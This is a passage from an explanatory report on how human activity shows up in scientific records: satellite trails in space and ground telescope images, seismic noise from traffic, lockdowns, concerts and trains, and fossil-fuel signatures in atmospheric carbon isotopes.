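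Spectrographs, which spread light by wavelength, are less sensitive to faint objects than cameras and often show no trail. The satellite's light blends into the background, so an astronomer may not know it is there.

### Telescopes in orbit

Hubble and several newer space telescopes are in low orbit, between 400 and 800 km up. Many satellites fly above them, and any of these can cross their view. The satellites reflect light from the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, and they also glow in the infrared because they are warm.

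For their 2023 paper *The impact of satellite trails on Hubble Space Telescope observations*, Kruk and colleagues counted trails in Hubble images from 2002 to 2021. They also derived a formula that adds up the chances of a satellite from each layer crossing Hubble's field of view. Borlaff and colleagues found that the counts, the formula and their own simulation agreed within the margin of error. In the simulation, 8.1% of Hubble exposures contain a trail when 20,000 objects are in orbit, about the number in mid-2025.

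Borlaff and two co-authors published an earlier version of this simulation in *Nature* in December 2025. They modelled four telescopes: Hubble, NASA's infrared survey telescope SPHEREx, China's planned Xuntian and Europe's proposed ARRAKIHS. Nature Asia's *Light pollution from satellites threatens space-based astronomy* (2025) gives the results for 560,000 satellites, the number companies and governments had proposed by then. Trails would appear in 39.6% of Hubble's images and about 96% of those from the other three. Xuntian would have the most trails, with an average of 92 per exposure, followed by ARRAKIHS with 69, SPHEREx with 5.64 and Hubble with 2.14.

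If an average of 2.14 trails per exposure fell at random, about 88% of Hubble exposures would contain at least one. The forecast is much lower, which means that some exposures would have many trails while most would have none, probably because the number of sunlit satellites in view depends on where the telescope points and how long the exposure lasts.

Images from SPHEREx allowed a test of the forecast. The telescope began its survey in May 2025 from an orbit 700 km up, with a field of view of 11 by 3.5 degrees and exposures of 112 seconds. Borlaff and colleagues picked 6,000 images at random from the first five months and searched them by eye, because no automatic method yet worked on SPHEREx data. Detection was difficult partly because of the telescope's safeguard against cosmic rays. The telescope reads each pixel about every 1.5 seconds and stops adding light if the signal jumps. When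 a bright satellite passes, this blanks out the middle of the trail but leaves its two edges, which look like railway tracks.

The team found at least one trail in 73.3% of the images, and an average of 2.18 per image. The original model had predicted 78.0% and 2.42, and both observed values lie within its margin of error. An updated model, with more accurate satellite sizes and more debris, gave 72.1% and 2.19. The original prediction is the fairer test, since the team published the update alongside the observations. Four people who searched the same images typically differed by about 0.4 trails per image, so the updated average matches the observed one so closely partly by luck.

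A contaminated image is usually still useful. In the simulation for 2025, trails appeared in nearly three quarters of SPHEREx's images but covered only about 0.07% of its field of view. The harm depends on what the image is for. Hainaut points out that a survey counting distant galaxies loses a little area to each trail, while an astronomer studying one object may lose nothing unless the trail crosses it or spoils the estimate of the background.

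### From 14,000 satellites to a million

More than 14,000 satellites were in orbit in July 2026, up from about 2,000 in 2019, according to ESO's *Beyond the limit* (2026). Dead satellites and debris bring the total to 32,000. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) puts the company's fleet at over 10,000. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) authorised a second batch of 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites.

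Far more satellites have been proposed, though many may never fly. In February 2026 the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's public list contained 1,766,623 planned satellites, including more than 300,000 from the company E-Space and nearly 200,000 in two Chinese constellations. The largest project, SpaceX's Starmind, would put AI data centres in orbit, where they could draw on almost continuous sunlight. The application covers up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km (FCC, 2026).

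The FCC approved the project on 25 November 2026. *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the commission attached conditions and deferred part of the application. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the approved satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

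Borlaff and colleagues had already added Starmind and the two Chinese constellations to their forecast.

| Satellites and debris in orbit | Hubble exposures with a trail | Hubble field covered by trails | Trails per SPHEREx exposure | SPHEREx field covered by trails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8.1% | 0.02% | 2.2 | 0.07% |
| 100,000 | 32.4% | 0.26% | 10 | 0.76% |
| 500,000 | 57.4% | 2.4% | 51 | 4.0% |
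| 1,000,000 | 72.4% | 4.7% | 102 | 7.9% |
| 1,840,000 | 84.8% | 9.3% | 189 | 14.7% |

The earlier version of the model predicted about 9 trails per SPHEREx exposure with a million satellites in orbit, compared with 102 here. Altitude explains most of the change. SPHEREx always points close to straight up, so it sees only satellites well above it, and the team placed the new constellations between 1,000 and 21,500 km. But a sample layout in SpaceX's filing puts about half of the Starmind satellites between 686 and 744 km, close to SPHEREx's own height, and the rest between 946 and 1,002 km. If SpaceX builds something like that, the figures for SPHEREx are probably too high. The match with the 2025 images supports the team's method but cannot confirm their assumptions about future satellites.

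### ESO's limit of 100,000

Hainaut's study covers telescopes on the ground. In his simulation of a million Starmind satellites, all at magnitude 7, Very Large Telescope images had an average of 4.3 trails when taken overhead and 11.5 when taken low in the sky on the Sun's side. He counted a strip five arcseconds wide along each trail as lost (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The loss was 6% of the image overhead and 16% low on the Sun's side, with a peak of 28% in the most crowded part of the sky. By comparison, the site loses about 10% of its observing time to bad weather and less than 3% to equipment failures.

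About half of the satellites would follow the line between day and night around the Earth, and observers would see them only during twilight. Hainaut spread these satellites over ordinary orbits instead, which probably overstates the number of trails later in the night. But he also assumed magnitude 7, which he considers optimistic for spacecraft that need large solar panels and radiators, so the satellites may be brighter than that.

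Brightness matters most for Rubin. At magnitude 7, the million satellites would leave 12 to 31 trails in each image but spoil only 1 to 3% of it. At magnitude 6, about 2.5 times brighter, the trails would start to saturate the chips, and the loss would rise to 39% overhead and 162% on the Sun's side, where trails and their ghosts would cover the average pixel more than once. At magnitude 5, most of Rubin's observations would be lost, and close to 2,000 satellites would be visible to the naked eye an hour after sunset, compared with the four to five thousand stars people can typically see.

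A second team's 2026 analysis of 32 million brightness observations, *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy*, reached a similar conclusion. It estimates that a million satellites could compromise nearly all images with exposures of a few seconds that cover a few degrees of sky, for several hours each night.

ESO wants no more than 100,000 satellites in total, all fainter than magnitude 7. At that number, telescopes would lose about as much data to trails as to equipment failures. Hainaut told ESO that the limit was "not a hard number" and that he would prefer 50,000.

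Some proposals would cause trouble with far fewer satellites. Reflect Orbital, a US company, plans 50,000 large mirrors by 2035 to sell sunlight at night. Hainaut calculates that even if every beam were pointed away from observatories, light scattered in the air would add roughly three to four times the natural brightness of a dark sky. Observers everywhere would then need much longer exposures, even in parts of the sky without trails. The FCC authorised a demonstration mirror in July 2026.

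### What operators have offered

SpaceX replied to astronomers' objections in its March 2026 filing with the FCC. It called low brightness a core design requirement for Starmind, with a goal of magnitude 7. Engineers were testing ways to shade the satellites' bodies, radiators and solar panels or turn them away from the ground. They were also testing computer models that predict how bright each design would look from Earth. SpaceX also promised to deploy the satellites in phases. It acknowledged that infrared telescopes could detect the data centres' waste heat, for which no accepted limit exists.

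Operators have made satellites fainter, for example by giving the Earth-facing side a mirror-like coating that reflects sunlight away from the ground. But satellites have also grown. Borlaff and colleagues compare an older Starlink design of 26 square metres with a newer one of 125. If both reflect the same share of sunlight, the larger one is about 1.7 magnitudes brighter, which cancels much of the benefit of darkening. A darker surface can also run hotter and shine more brightly in the infrared. AST SpaceMobile's phone-service satellites have antennas of 223 square metres, and observers have measured them at about 36 times the recommended brightness.

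Meeting the magnitude 7 goal would protect cameras like Rubin's from saturation but would not remove the trails, since large telescopes easily detect much fainter satellites. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Impact astronomy, pollute the atmosphere, risk major collisions* (2026) quotes ESO's response to the approval: individual satellites are getting fainter, but a million of them would leave more streaks than astronomers can mitigate. For space telescopes, Borlaff and his co-authors suggested keeping satellites in orbits below the telescopes, but warned that emissions from lower satellites could affect the ozone layer.

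No US regulator has made the brightness goal binding. SpaceX argued that the FCC had no power to regulate brightness, and in its ruling the commission treated effects on astronomy as outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society replied that the FCC should consider these effects because no other licensing agency can. The commission took a similar position on Reflect Orbital's mirror, according to the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, although that licence includes a commitment to coordinate with NASA and the National Science Foundation.

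### What trails reveal about people

The direction of a satellite's trail reflects the orbit that engineers chose for it. In the SPHEREx images, the trails form an X, and most are tilted about 55 degrees from the east-west direction. Borlaff and colleagues attribute this to the satellites' average inclination, the angle between an orbit and the equator, which is about 53 degrees. One arm of the X comes from satellites heading north and the other from those heading south. A satellite at that inclination never passes over a point more than 53 degrees from the equator, so it stays above the latitudes where most people live. Someone could work out the orbit from the images alone, but would need to know where people live to understand why it suits an internet company.

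Trails can also reveal a satellite's height. Some fade partway across an image as the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. The position of the shadow's edge is known at any moment, so the time and direction of the fading determine the satellite's distance.

Several parallel trails close together suggest a recent launch. SpaceX releases Starlink satellites in batches, checks them for one to three days, and then raises them to their working height over the next 15 to 17 days. So a tight line of satellites has probably been in orbit for less than three weeks.

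Over longer periods, the frequency of trails reflects the growth of the satellite industry. The number of active satellites rose from about 750 in 2000 to about 15,000 in early 2026, with most of the increase coming after SpaceX began launching Starlink in May 2019. The number of trails alone isn't enough to calculate the number of satellites, because a few thousand satellites in high orbits can mark more images than a larger fleet in low orbits.

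## What do ground-motion instruments record of daily life?

Nearly everyone shakes the ground, and seismometers, which measure ground motion, record traffic, trains, factories and even footsteps as well as earthquakes. Between earthquakes, the ground keeps up a continuous small vibration that seismologists call ambient seismic noise. Ocean waves and wind cause most of it below about 1 Hz.

### From ocean waves to footsteps

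The slowest ambient vibration is a hum of the whole Earth at 0.002 to 0.02 Hz. The oceans produce faster vibrations called microseisms, which *Effect of coronavirus lockdowns on the ambient seismic noise levels in Gujarat* (Roy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) places between 0.04 and 1 Hz. The strongest microseisms arise where ocean waves travelling in opposite directions meet, because the combined waves press on the sea floor at twice the frequency of either. Waves that arrive every ten seconds therefore shake the ground at about 0.2 Hz.

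D'Onofrio, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *First results from a borehole network for the seismic characterization*, recorded this peak in boreholes near the point where Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands meet. Its daily strength followed the average wave height across the North Atlantic with a correlation coefficient of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. At about 1 Hz, the vibration was 24 to 31 dB weaker than at the ocean peak.

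Human sources dominate ground motion at higher frequencies. *The 2020 coronavirus lockdown and seismic monitoring of anthropic activities* (Poli, Boaga and colleagues, 2020) found that this was true above about 2 Hz in northern Italy. The University of Auckland's *The quiet Earth* (2020) lists walking, cars, trains, heavy industry and construction among the sources that seismographs pick up.

Wind and surf can also shake the ground above 1 Hz, so frequency alone does not always separate human from natural vibration. *Seismic monitoring of the Auckland Volcanic Field during New Zealand's COVID-19 lockdown* (van Wijk, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2021) describes two surface stations on the coast near Auckland that are about 25 times noisier than the rest of the local network. Their noise rises and falls with wind speed, probably because storms bring larger swells, and it hides any human signal.

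### Distance and depth

Much of the vibration from traffic travels as surface waves, which spread outwards along the ground like ripples on a pond. In a simple model, their amplitude at a distance r from the source is proportional to

(1/√r) × exp(−πfr / Qv)

where f is the frequency, v is the wave speed and Q measures how little energy the ground absorbs in each cycle. The first factor describes the spreading of the wave over a larger circle, and the second describes absorption. Take soft ground with a Q of 50 and a wave speed of 500 metres per second. Over one kilometre, absorption weakens a 2 Hz vibration by about 2 dB and a 10 Hz vibration by about 11 dB.

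Seismologists measured this effect directly when a strike completely shut down the London subway. *Temporal changes in anthropogenic seismic noise levels* (Nimiya, Ikeda and Tsuji, 2021) describes how these other seismologists compared recordings from before and during the shutdown. Vibration above 25 Hz fell clearly within 100 metres of a line but not at about 600 metres.

Surface waves also weaken exponentially with depth, over a distance comparable to their wavelength, which is wave speed divided by frequency. At a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, a 10 Hz wave is 100 metres long and has almost vanished at a depth of 300 metres, while a 2 Hz wave is 500 metres long and still moves the rock there. Body waves, which travel through the interior of the rock, do not weaken with depth this way. Di Giovanni (2026) explains in *Environmental noise challenges for the Einstein Telescope* that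 they make up most of the vibration that remains deep underground.

### Days, weeks and holidays

Ground vibration from human activity is usually stronger by day than by night and stronger on weekdays than at weekends. At a sensor 380 metres below Auckland, van Wijk and colleagues measured ground accelerations of 6 to 12 micrometres per second squared on weekdays and less than 2 at night, and Sundays were especially quiet.

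The weekly cycle is better evidence of human activity than the daily one. Wind and waves can also vary with the time of day, and van Wijk and colleagues attribute some of Auckland's day-night difference to ocean swell, but no known natural source of ground vibration repeats every seven days. Air pollution also has a weekly cycle.

Holidays interrupt the pattern differently from place to place. *Urban seismic monitoring in Brasília, Brazil* shows a drop from the Saturday of Carnival to the following Wednesday that resembles a long weekend. Poli and colleagues' recordings show the Christmas break clearly in Milan but hardly at all at their station in Florence. They suggest that tourism may keep Florence busy over the holidays.

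### The lockdowns of 2020

In early 2020, governments stopped much of this activity within a few months. Seismologists could then compare recordings from the same instruments, in the same places, before and after the number of people moving around fell sharply.

For *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures* (2020), Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues collected recordings from 337 seismometers, including inexpensive ones that volunteers run, and got usable data from 268. These 268 stations were in 117 countries, according to *COVID-19 lockdown caused 50% global reduction in human-linked Earth vibrations* (2020), a press release from Imperial College London.

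The team measured vertical motion between 4 and 14 Hz. Lecocq told Science News that oceans and weather have more influence at lower frequencies, while sediments absorb higher frequencies more easily. A common way to express the strength of the vibration in such a band is the root-mean-square displacement,

d = √( ∫ P(f) df )

where P(f) is the power spectrum of the ground's displacement and the integral covers the chosen frequencies. For each station the team took the median amplitude for each day, so that an earthquake or a single lorry would have little effect, and expressed it as a percentage change from the level before lockdown. Because this is a change in amplitude, a fall of 50% is about 6 dB.

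Noise fell markedly at 185 of the 268 stations (69%). Median noise across those 185 stations dropped by as much as 50% between March and May 2020, during the longest and most widespread quiet period on record. The press release overstates this as an average fall of 50%. That figure is the largest fall in the median, which excludes the 83 stations where the team detected no lockdown effect.

The quiet began in China in late January, spread to Italy and the rest of Europe, and reached most other regions in March and April. In Enshi, a city in Hubei province, noise dropped for the Chinese New Year, as it does every year, but this time it stayed low for several weeks, until the quarantine ended. Noise in Beijing had not returned to its usual level by the end of the study.

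| Place | Fall in amplitude | In decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 50% | 6.0 |
| Barbados | about 45% | 5.2 |
| Brussels | 33% | 3.5 |
| Rundu, Namibia | more than 25% | more than 2.5 |
| Central Park, New York (Sunday nights) | 10% | 0.9 |

In Barbados the noise started to fall one to two weeks before the curfew of 28 March. Flights to the island began to decline after 21 March, and Lecocq and colleagues suggest that departing tourists explain part of the early drop. Seismometers at some schools and universities recorded 20% less noise than during ordinary school holidays, presumably because the surrounding streets had emptied as well.

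The team also compared the noise with mobility data from phones, which track how often people visit places such as shops and workplaces. Worldwide, the correlation exceeded 0.9 for many types of place, while time spent at home moved in the opposite direction. The correlations are high partly because the shock was so large, since any two records that fall sharply in March and recover by summer will correlate strongly. The early drop in Barbados is more persuasive, because the noise fell when people changed their behavior rather than on the date of the official order.

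The 268 stations were spread across 117 countries, an average of just over two each, so one station's surroundings could determine the result for a whole country. Sources less than a kilometre away usually dominate human seismic noise, and a single building site can change a station's record. In Brussels, a microphone beside a main road recorded a larger fall in noise than the seismometer, which suggests the seismometer was responding to many sources besides the nearby traffic. Weather also caused variation, as on an uninhabited island near Auckland, where strong winds and high waves produced noisy spells in the middle of the lockdown.

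The lower noise made some earthquakes easier to detect. A magnitude 5.0 earthquake in Mexico was visible without filtering on an inexpensive seismometer in the city of Querétaro, 380 km away, where noise had fallen by about 40%. In Auckland, Van Wijk and colleagues found no more local earthquakes during lockdown than at other times. They searched for vibrations with the same shape as known earthquakes, which raised the number found over seven and a half months from five to 35. This method depends less on loudness, and the area has few earthquakes to find.

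### Factories in Gujarat and traffic in Italy

Regional studies can link a change in noise to a particular activity. Roy and colleagues compared noise at 12 stations in Gujarat, in western India, before and after the national lockdown began on 25 March 2020. Levels dropped by 1 to 19 dB, and the daytime amplitude in populated areas fell by 27 to 79%.

The largest change came at a station surrounded by ceramics factories. The amplitude it recorded between 5 and 15 Hz fell by 79% during the day and 87% at night, or about 14 and 18 dB. The large drop at night suggests that the factories were a major source, since they normally run around the clock. In one district, the network recorded few or no seismic events while work was suspended during the lockdown, which supported the local institute's view that many of the "earthquakes" there were quarry blasts.

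Roy and colleagues conclude that noise at remote stations barely changed, but their results vary from station to station. At one isolated station, noise fell by only 7% during the day and rose by about a third at night. At three other stations they describe as remote, daytime noise fell by 29 to 35%. A station can be far from a city but close to a road or a dam where people work.

In northern Italy, Poli and colleagues found that ground-motion energy above 2 Hz fell by about 50% at most stations. This is a fall of about 3 dB, or 29% in amplitude. The largest global fall was about 50% in amplitude, or 6 dB.

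The noise in Italy fell gradually from late February, when the first towns locked down, until the government shut non-essential industry on 22 March. Phone data showed a similar trend. Poli and colleagues conclude that road traffic, which fell early, contributes to noise across the whole range of frequencies that people generate, though they also mention press reports that some factories closed before the government required it. In *COVID-19 lockdown and its latency in Northern Italy*, Piccinini, Giunchi and colleagues (2020) found that noise fell slowly and unevenly, and almost not at all in some places, especially in the first week.

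### Work and leisure in Tokyo

Nimiya and colleagues tried to separate economic activity from leisure by comparing weekdays with Sundays. They used recordings from April 2017 to March 2021 from 101 stations around Tokyo, with sensors about 20 metres underground. They examined two frequency bands, 4 to 14 Hz and 20 to 45 Hz.

In the higher band, noise changed as much with the seasons as it did with the pandemic. Many of the stations are in schools, and weekday noise dipped every year during the school holidays in late March and August. The team therefore averaged the seasonal pattern from the two years before April 2019 and subtracted it. Noise in the higher band had appeared to rise in autumn 2020, during a government campaign to encourage domestic travel, but the rise disappeared after this correction.

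Japan's first state of emergency in Tokyo lasted from 7 April to 25 May 2020. When it ended, daytime noise returned to its earlier level immediately on weekdays but only gradually on Sundays. During the second emergency, from January to March 2021, daytime noise fell on Sundays and stayed about the same on weekdays. Nimiya and colleagues conclude that people went back to work at once but kept avoiding unnecessary outings.

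The difference between weekdays and Sundays appeared in both emergencies, so it is probably real. Sunday noise also began to rise halfway through the second emergency, while infections were falling. The study interprets this rise as a decline in public concern about the virus, which is more speculative. The recordings show more activity on Sundays, but people might have gone out more for other reasons, such as warmer weather or boredom. A two-year average is also a short baseline for judging what is normal in February or March.

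### Two concerts in Hamburg

An instrument in Hamburg recorded the songs a crowd was moving to. ALPS II, an experiment that searches for new particles, uses pairs of mirrors in a former accelerator tunnel about 26 metres underground. Kozlowski, Frädrich and Spector (2026) used one pair to measure tiny changes in the tunnel's length (*Absolute Length Sensing in a Long-Baseline, High-Finesse Optical Cavity*).

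Laser light builds up between two mirrors only at certain frequencies. The spacing between these frequencies is

f₀ = c / 2L

where c is the speed of light and L is the distance between the mirrors. For this pair L is 123 metres, so f₀ is about 1.22 MHz. If the ground stretches and L grows by one part in a billion, or about 0.12 micrometres, f₀ shrinks by one part in a billion. The team kept one laser on one of the permitted frequencies and set a second laser 80 steps away. As the length changed, the second laser drifted out of tune, and the team calculated the change in length from the shift in its phase.

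On 23 and 24 July 2024, Taylor Swift performed for 50,000 people in a stadium 1.1 km from the mirrors. The spectrum of the ground motion had peaks at the published tempos of her songs and at simple multiples of those tempos. A song at 120 beats a minute, for example, would produce a peak at 2 Hz. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the peaks to the crowd moving in time with the music. They are very likely right, because concert loudspeakers produce hardly any sound at such low frequencies.

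Recordings of the same song on the two nights had correlations as high as 0.96 over its full length. The concerts also followed nearly the same schedule, and many features of the three-hour recordings matched to within a minute. "Love Story" produced the strongest motion on both nights, and "Shake It Off" released the most energy in total.

The correlation of 0.96 is the best match, not a typical one. It also reflects the music, which set the same tempo on both nights, more than any similarity between the two crowds. Someone with only the ground recordings could tell that a large group had moved in rhythm for three hours and did nearly the same the next evening, but matching the rhythms to songs required a list of tempos. Seismologists had already recorded concerts from the same tour in Seattle, Los Angeles and Dublin.

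### Under Auckland

Auckland stands on an active volcanic field, and seven of the ten seismometers in its monitoring network are in boreholes to reduce noise from people and weather. The sensor 380 metres underground in the suburb of Herne Bay still clearly recorded the COVID-19 lockdown. Lecocq and colleagues found that the noise it recorded between 4 and 14 Hz halved. Van Wijk and colleagues found that noise on weekdays during the lockdown resembled noise on ordinary Sundays.

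The noise at Herne Bay matched phone data on visits to grocery shops and pharmacies particularly well. Food and medicine were among the few permitted reasons to go out, so these visits probably rose and fell with the city's remaining traffic as a whole. The match does not show that the sensor was recording shoppers, even though a grocery and a medical centre are less than 2 km away.

Another sensor at almost the same depth, 371 metres, is on a peninsula away from the city centre. Its recordings show no weekly cycle or lockdown effect, even though it is in line with the airport's runways. The contrast suggests that distance from people mattered more than a few hundred metres of depth. A third deep sensor, under the Eden Park stadium, records a continuous vibration near 50 Hz, the frequency of New Zealand's mains electricity, but van Wijk and colleagues do not identify the vibration's source.

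The choice of frequencies affects such comparisons. Lecocq and colleagues report a weekly cycle and a halving of noise at the sensor just under 100 metres beneath the uninhabited island. Van Wijk and colleagues report no weekly cycle there and only a small fall during lockdown. Van Wijk's team included all frequencies from 0.1 to 50 Hz, so ocean noise probably obscured most of the human signal.

Some underground sites are much quieter. *Characterisation of the Bedretto Underground Site for Fundamental Physics Experiments* (2025) reports that ground motion between 1 and 100 Hz in a tunnel in the Swiss Alps was at least ten times smaller (20 dB) than at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and at Fermilab, near Chicago.

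### Trains at an Einstein Telescope site

Seismic noise from people is now a factor in choosing a site for the Einstein Telescope, which would be one of Europe's largest scientific instruments. It would detect gravitational waves, the tiny stretching and squeezing of space caused by colliding black holes and neutron stars, by measuring the distances between mirrors 10 to 15 km apart. Present detectors work down to about 20 Hz, but the new one should reach 2 Hz, well within the frequency range of vibrations caused by people.

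Ground motion shakes the mirrors' suspensions, which engineers can largely prevent with isolation systems. It also squeezes the surrounding rock, and the changes in density alter the gravitational pull on the mirrors. No isolation system can block this effect, called Newtonian noise. Di Giovanni gives it as the main reason for planning to build the detector 200 to 300 metres underground.

The three candidate sites are an area around a former mine in Sardinia, the Lausitz region in eastern Germany, and the border area between Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Scientists are also comparing two designs, a single triangle and a pair of widely separated L-shaped detectors. Di Giovanni expected their final comparison by the end of 2026, after which representatives of the participating governments would decide.

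In the border area, D'Onofrio and colleagues recorded ground motion at four boreholes between January and August 2026, with the deepest sensors 250 to 320 metres down. They placed two of the boreholes beside a railway to learn how vibration travels through the local rock, so recordings from those two do not represent the noise at the planned detector. To find passing trains, they divided the recordings into two-hour blocks and looked for periods of at least ten seconds when vibration between 2 and 15 Hz rose about 8 to 9 dB above the block's typical level.

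The borehole closest to the track had 17,488 such events, or about 3.5 an hour. Its surface sensor was 60 metres from the track, and its deep sensor was 280 metres below ground. All four boreholes, including two about 2 km from the track, recorded one train at 02:48 UTC on 12 July. Between 3 and 15 Hz, the train raised vibration by as much as 30 to 50 dB, or to 1,000 to 100,000 times the background power, with the greatest increase nearest the track.

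D'Onofrio and colleagues also worked out the trains' direction and approximate speed. Of the events at the second borehole beside the railway, 84% matched one at the first, usually about 40 seconds earlier or later depending on the direction of travel. The points on the track closest to the two boreholes are about 0.9 km apart, which gives a speed of 65 to 110 km per hour. The recordings contained 5,909 trains in one direction and 6,140 in the other.

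A sensor in a 250-metre-deep borehole about 2 km from the railway detected fewer trains, 1,099 in one direction and 587 in the other. Trains in the first direction had produced about 2.8 dB more power near the track and had taken longer to pass, so they were probably longer or slower. The extra power lifted more of their signals above the background at the borehole.

Between 8 and 15 Hz, vibration from the trains was about 25 dB weaker at this borehole than at one beside the line, but this borehole was also quieter than the surface. The two boreholes farthest from the line recorded the train of 12 July while the surface sensors directly above them did not, because depth had weakened the local background noise, which was 20 to 30 dB higher at the surface.

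After the team excluded trains and other short events, all four boreholes had nearly the same background noise, which was still 5 to 8 dB higher around midday than in the early hours. This is why the distant borehole detected most of its trains at night, when weaker vibrations could stand out. Earlier measurements in the area suggested that placing instruments deeper than about 250 metres would reduce noise only slightly more, because the remaining body waves weaken little with depth.

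The team identified individual sources only tentatively, because it had no reliable record of rail traffic. It suspects that quarry blasts caused 69 sudden events that reached three boreholes almost simultaneously, mostly between 10:00 and 13:00 UTC. A steady vibration at 3.125 Hz may come from a machine such as a pump or fan, but nobody has found it. The team has not yet calculated how much Newtonian noise the trains would cause, which depends on motion in all directions close to each mirror.

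### LIGO and the working week

LIGO, which operates two surface gravitational-wave detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, records ground vibration from human activity. *Analysis of LIGO glitches* (2025) examined ground motion during the observing run that began in May 2023. Vibration in the frequency band associated with human activity dropped at weekends, and logging near one detector pushed it above 600 nanometres per second. The study found no clear relationship between this vibration and glitches, short bursts of noise that can resemble real signals, either during the logging or in the rest of the data. The logging alone would be a weak test because ocean-driven vibration, a major cause of glitches, happened to be low at the time.

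People's working hours affect how likely LIGO is to detect a signal. Scientists added simulated signals to the detector data at a constant rate to learn which kinds the search software would find. Essick (2025), in *Can LIGO Detect Daylight Savings Time?*, found that the chance of detecting one followed a weekly cycle. On Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays, it varied by about 30% between day and night. This variation mostly disappeared at weekends, and the chance fell sharply on Tuesdays, when staff carry out maintenance.

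Almost all of the cycle came from when the detectors were running, not how noisy they were. This is probably because operators get the detectors working before they go home at about six in the evening. The detectors then run overnight until something disturbs them, on average after about six hours at one site and 11 at the other. When the clocks changed in November 2023, the cycle moved by about an hour.

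This trace comes from the recording process, because the operators' schedule affects which signals enter the catalogue. The schedule also affects where in the sky the signals appear to be concentrated. A detector is more sensitive in some directions than others, and the Earth's rotation points it at different parts of the sky at different hours. Essick reports that the chance of detection varied by at least 5% across the sky during the run, so an analyst who ignored the staff's working hours could mistake their effect for an uneven distribution of colliding black holes.

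## What has industry left in the carbon and ice records?

Carbon dioxide from burning fuel can stay in the air for centuries. It changes chemists' measurements of air samples and passes from the air into tree rings, seawater and shells.

The most direct trace is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The World Meteorological Organization's press release *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) puts the global average for 2025 at 426.8 parts per million (ppm), 153% of the 1750 level. The Met Office's *Rising greenhouse gas concentrations lead to ice loss and drying soils* gives 425.6 ppm for the same year and a pre-industrial level of about 278 ppm. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 427.7 ppm for 2026. Readings at a single place vary with the seasons. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, they peak in May, before northern plants draw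 down the gas over the summer. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports 432.0 ppm there for May 2026.

Carbon dioxide levels can rise naturally, as they did by roughly 80 ppm at the end of the last ice age. So to find the source of the recent rise, scientists examine the carbon atoms in the gas.

### Three kinds of carbon

Carbon occurs naturally as three isotopes, which are atoms with nearly the same chemistry but different masses. About 99% is carbon-12 and about 1% is carbon-13, both stable. Roughly one carbon atom in a trillion is radioactive carbon-14, also called radiocarbon. It forms high in the atmosphere, where cosmic rays produce neutrons that react with nitrogen.

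A plant takes in carbon-14 from the air while it lives. After it dies, half of the remaining carbon-14 decays every 5,700 years, so after 57,000 years only about a thousandth is left. Coal, oil and gas formed from organisms that died millions of years ago, so they contain no measurable carbon-14.

The carbon in fossil fuels also contains about 2% less carbon-13 than the carbon in air. Plants take up carbon-12 a little more readily during photosynthesis, and fuels made from plant material keep that imbalance. Geological processes deplete some fuels further, especially natural gas.

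Because these differences are small, scientists express them in parts per thousand, or per mil (‰), relative to a standard. For carbon-13 the measure is

δ¹³C = (R_sample / R_standard − 1) × 1,000‰

where R is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12. Graven, Keeling and Rogelj (2020), in *Changes to Carbon Isotopes in Atmospheric CO2 Over the Industrial Era*, give a global average for air of −6.6‰ in 1850 and −8.4‰ in 2015. Coal is at about −24‰ and natural gas at about −44‰.

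The measure for carbon-14, written Δ¹⁴C, is similar but includes two corrections. One allows for the carbon-14 that has decayed in a sample of known age, and the other removes the effect of processes that favour lighter atoms. These processes affect carbon-14 about twice as strongly as carbon-13, so a laboratory can calculate the second correction by measuring carbon-13. A leaf therefore has almost the same Δ¹⁴C as the air it grew in, though its δ¹³C is much lower. Air in 1850 was close to 0‰, while fossil fuel is at −1,000‰ because it contains no carbon-14.

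### The Suess effect

In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess reported that recent wood contained less carbon-14 than older wood, even after allowing for decay. A tree builds each ring from carbon that was in the air that year, so its rings hold a dated record of the atmosphere. Suess attributed the shortfall to fossil fuels, whose carbon dioxide dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. Scientists now call this dilution the Suess effect and use the same name for the fall in carbon-13.

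Suess published before long-term measurements of carbon dioxide in the air began, so his few tree-ring samples were some of the first evidence that industry was changing the atmosphere. But he underestimated the increase in carbon dioxide from fuel by about a factor of ten, as Schwartz, Hua and colleagues (2024) note in *Discussion*, a paper on how to present carbon-14 data.

A simple mixing calculation shows how the dilution works. Suppose that air contains 400 ppm of carbon dioxide at a Δ¹⁴C of 0‰, and that someone adds 4 ppm from fossil fuel. The amount of carbon-14 stays the same, but it is now part of 404 ppm. Its share falls to 400/404, or 0.990 of what it was, so Δ¹⁴C falls to about −10‰. Laboratories convert this measure to an age with

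age = −8,033 × ln(1 + Δ¹⁴C/1,000) years

which gives 80 years. (The 8,033 comes from an early estimate of the half-life that laboratories have kept for consistency.) A leaf that grew in this air would appear to be 80 years old on the day it opened.

The same 4 ppm would lower the air's δ¹³C by only about 0.2‰, from −8.4‰ to −8.6‰, if the fuel were at −28‰. This carbon-13 change is smaller but easier to detect, because laboratories measure carbon-13 in air to within 0.01 to 0.03‰ and carbon-14 to within 2 to 3‰. It is harder to interpret because plants and the ocean also affect carbon-13.

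The air constantly exchanges carbon dioxide with plants, soils and the sea, which weakens the dilution of carbon-14 by fossil carbon. Over the first half of the twentieth century, carbon dioxide in the air increased by about 5%. If all of the increase had been fossil carbon in a sealed atmosphere, the share of carbon-14 would have fallen by about 48‰, but tree rings show a fall of about 25‰.

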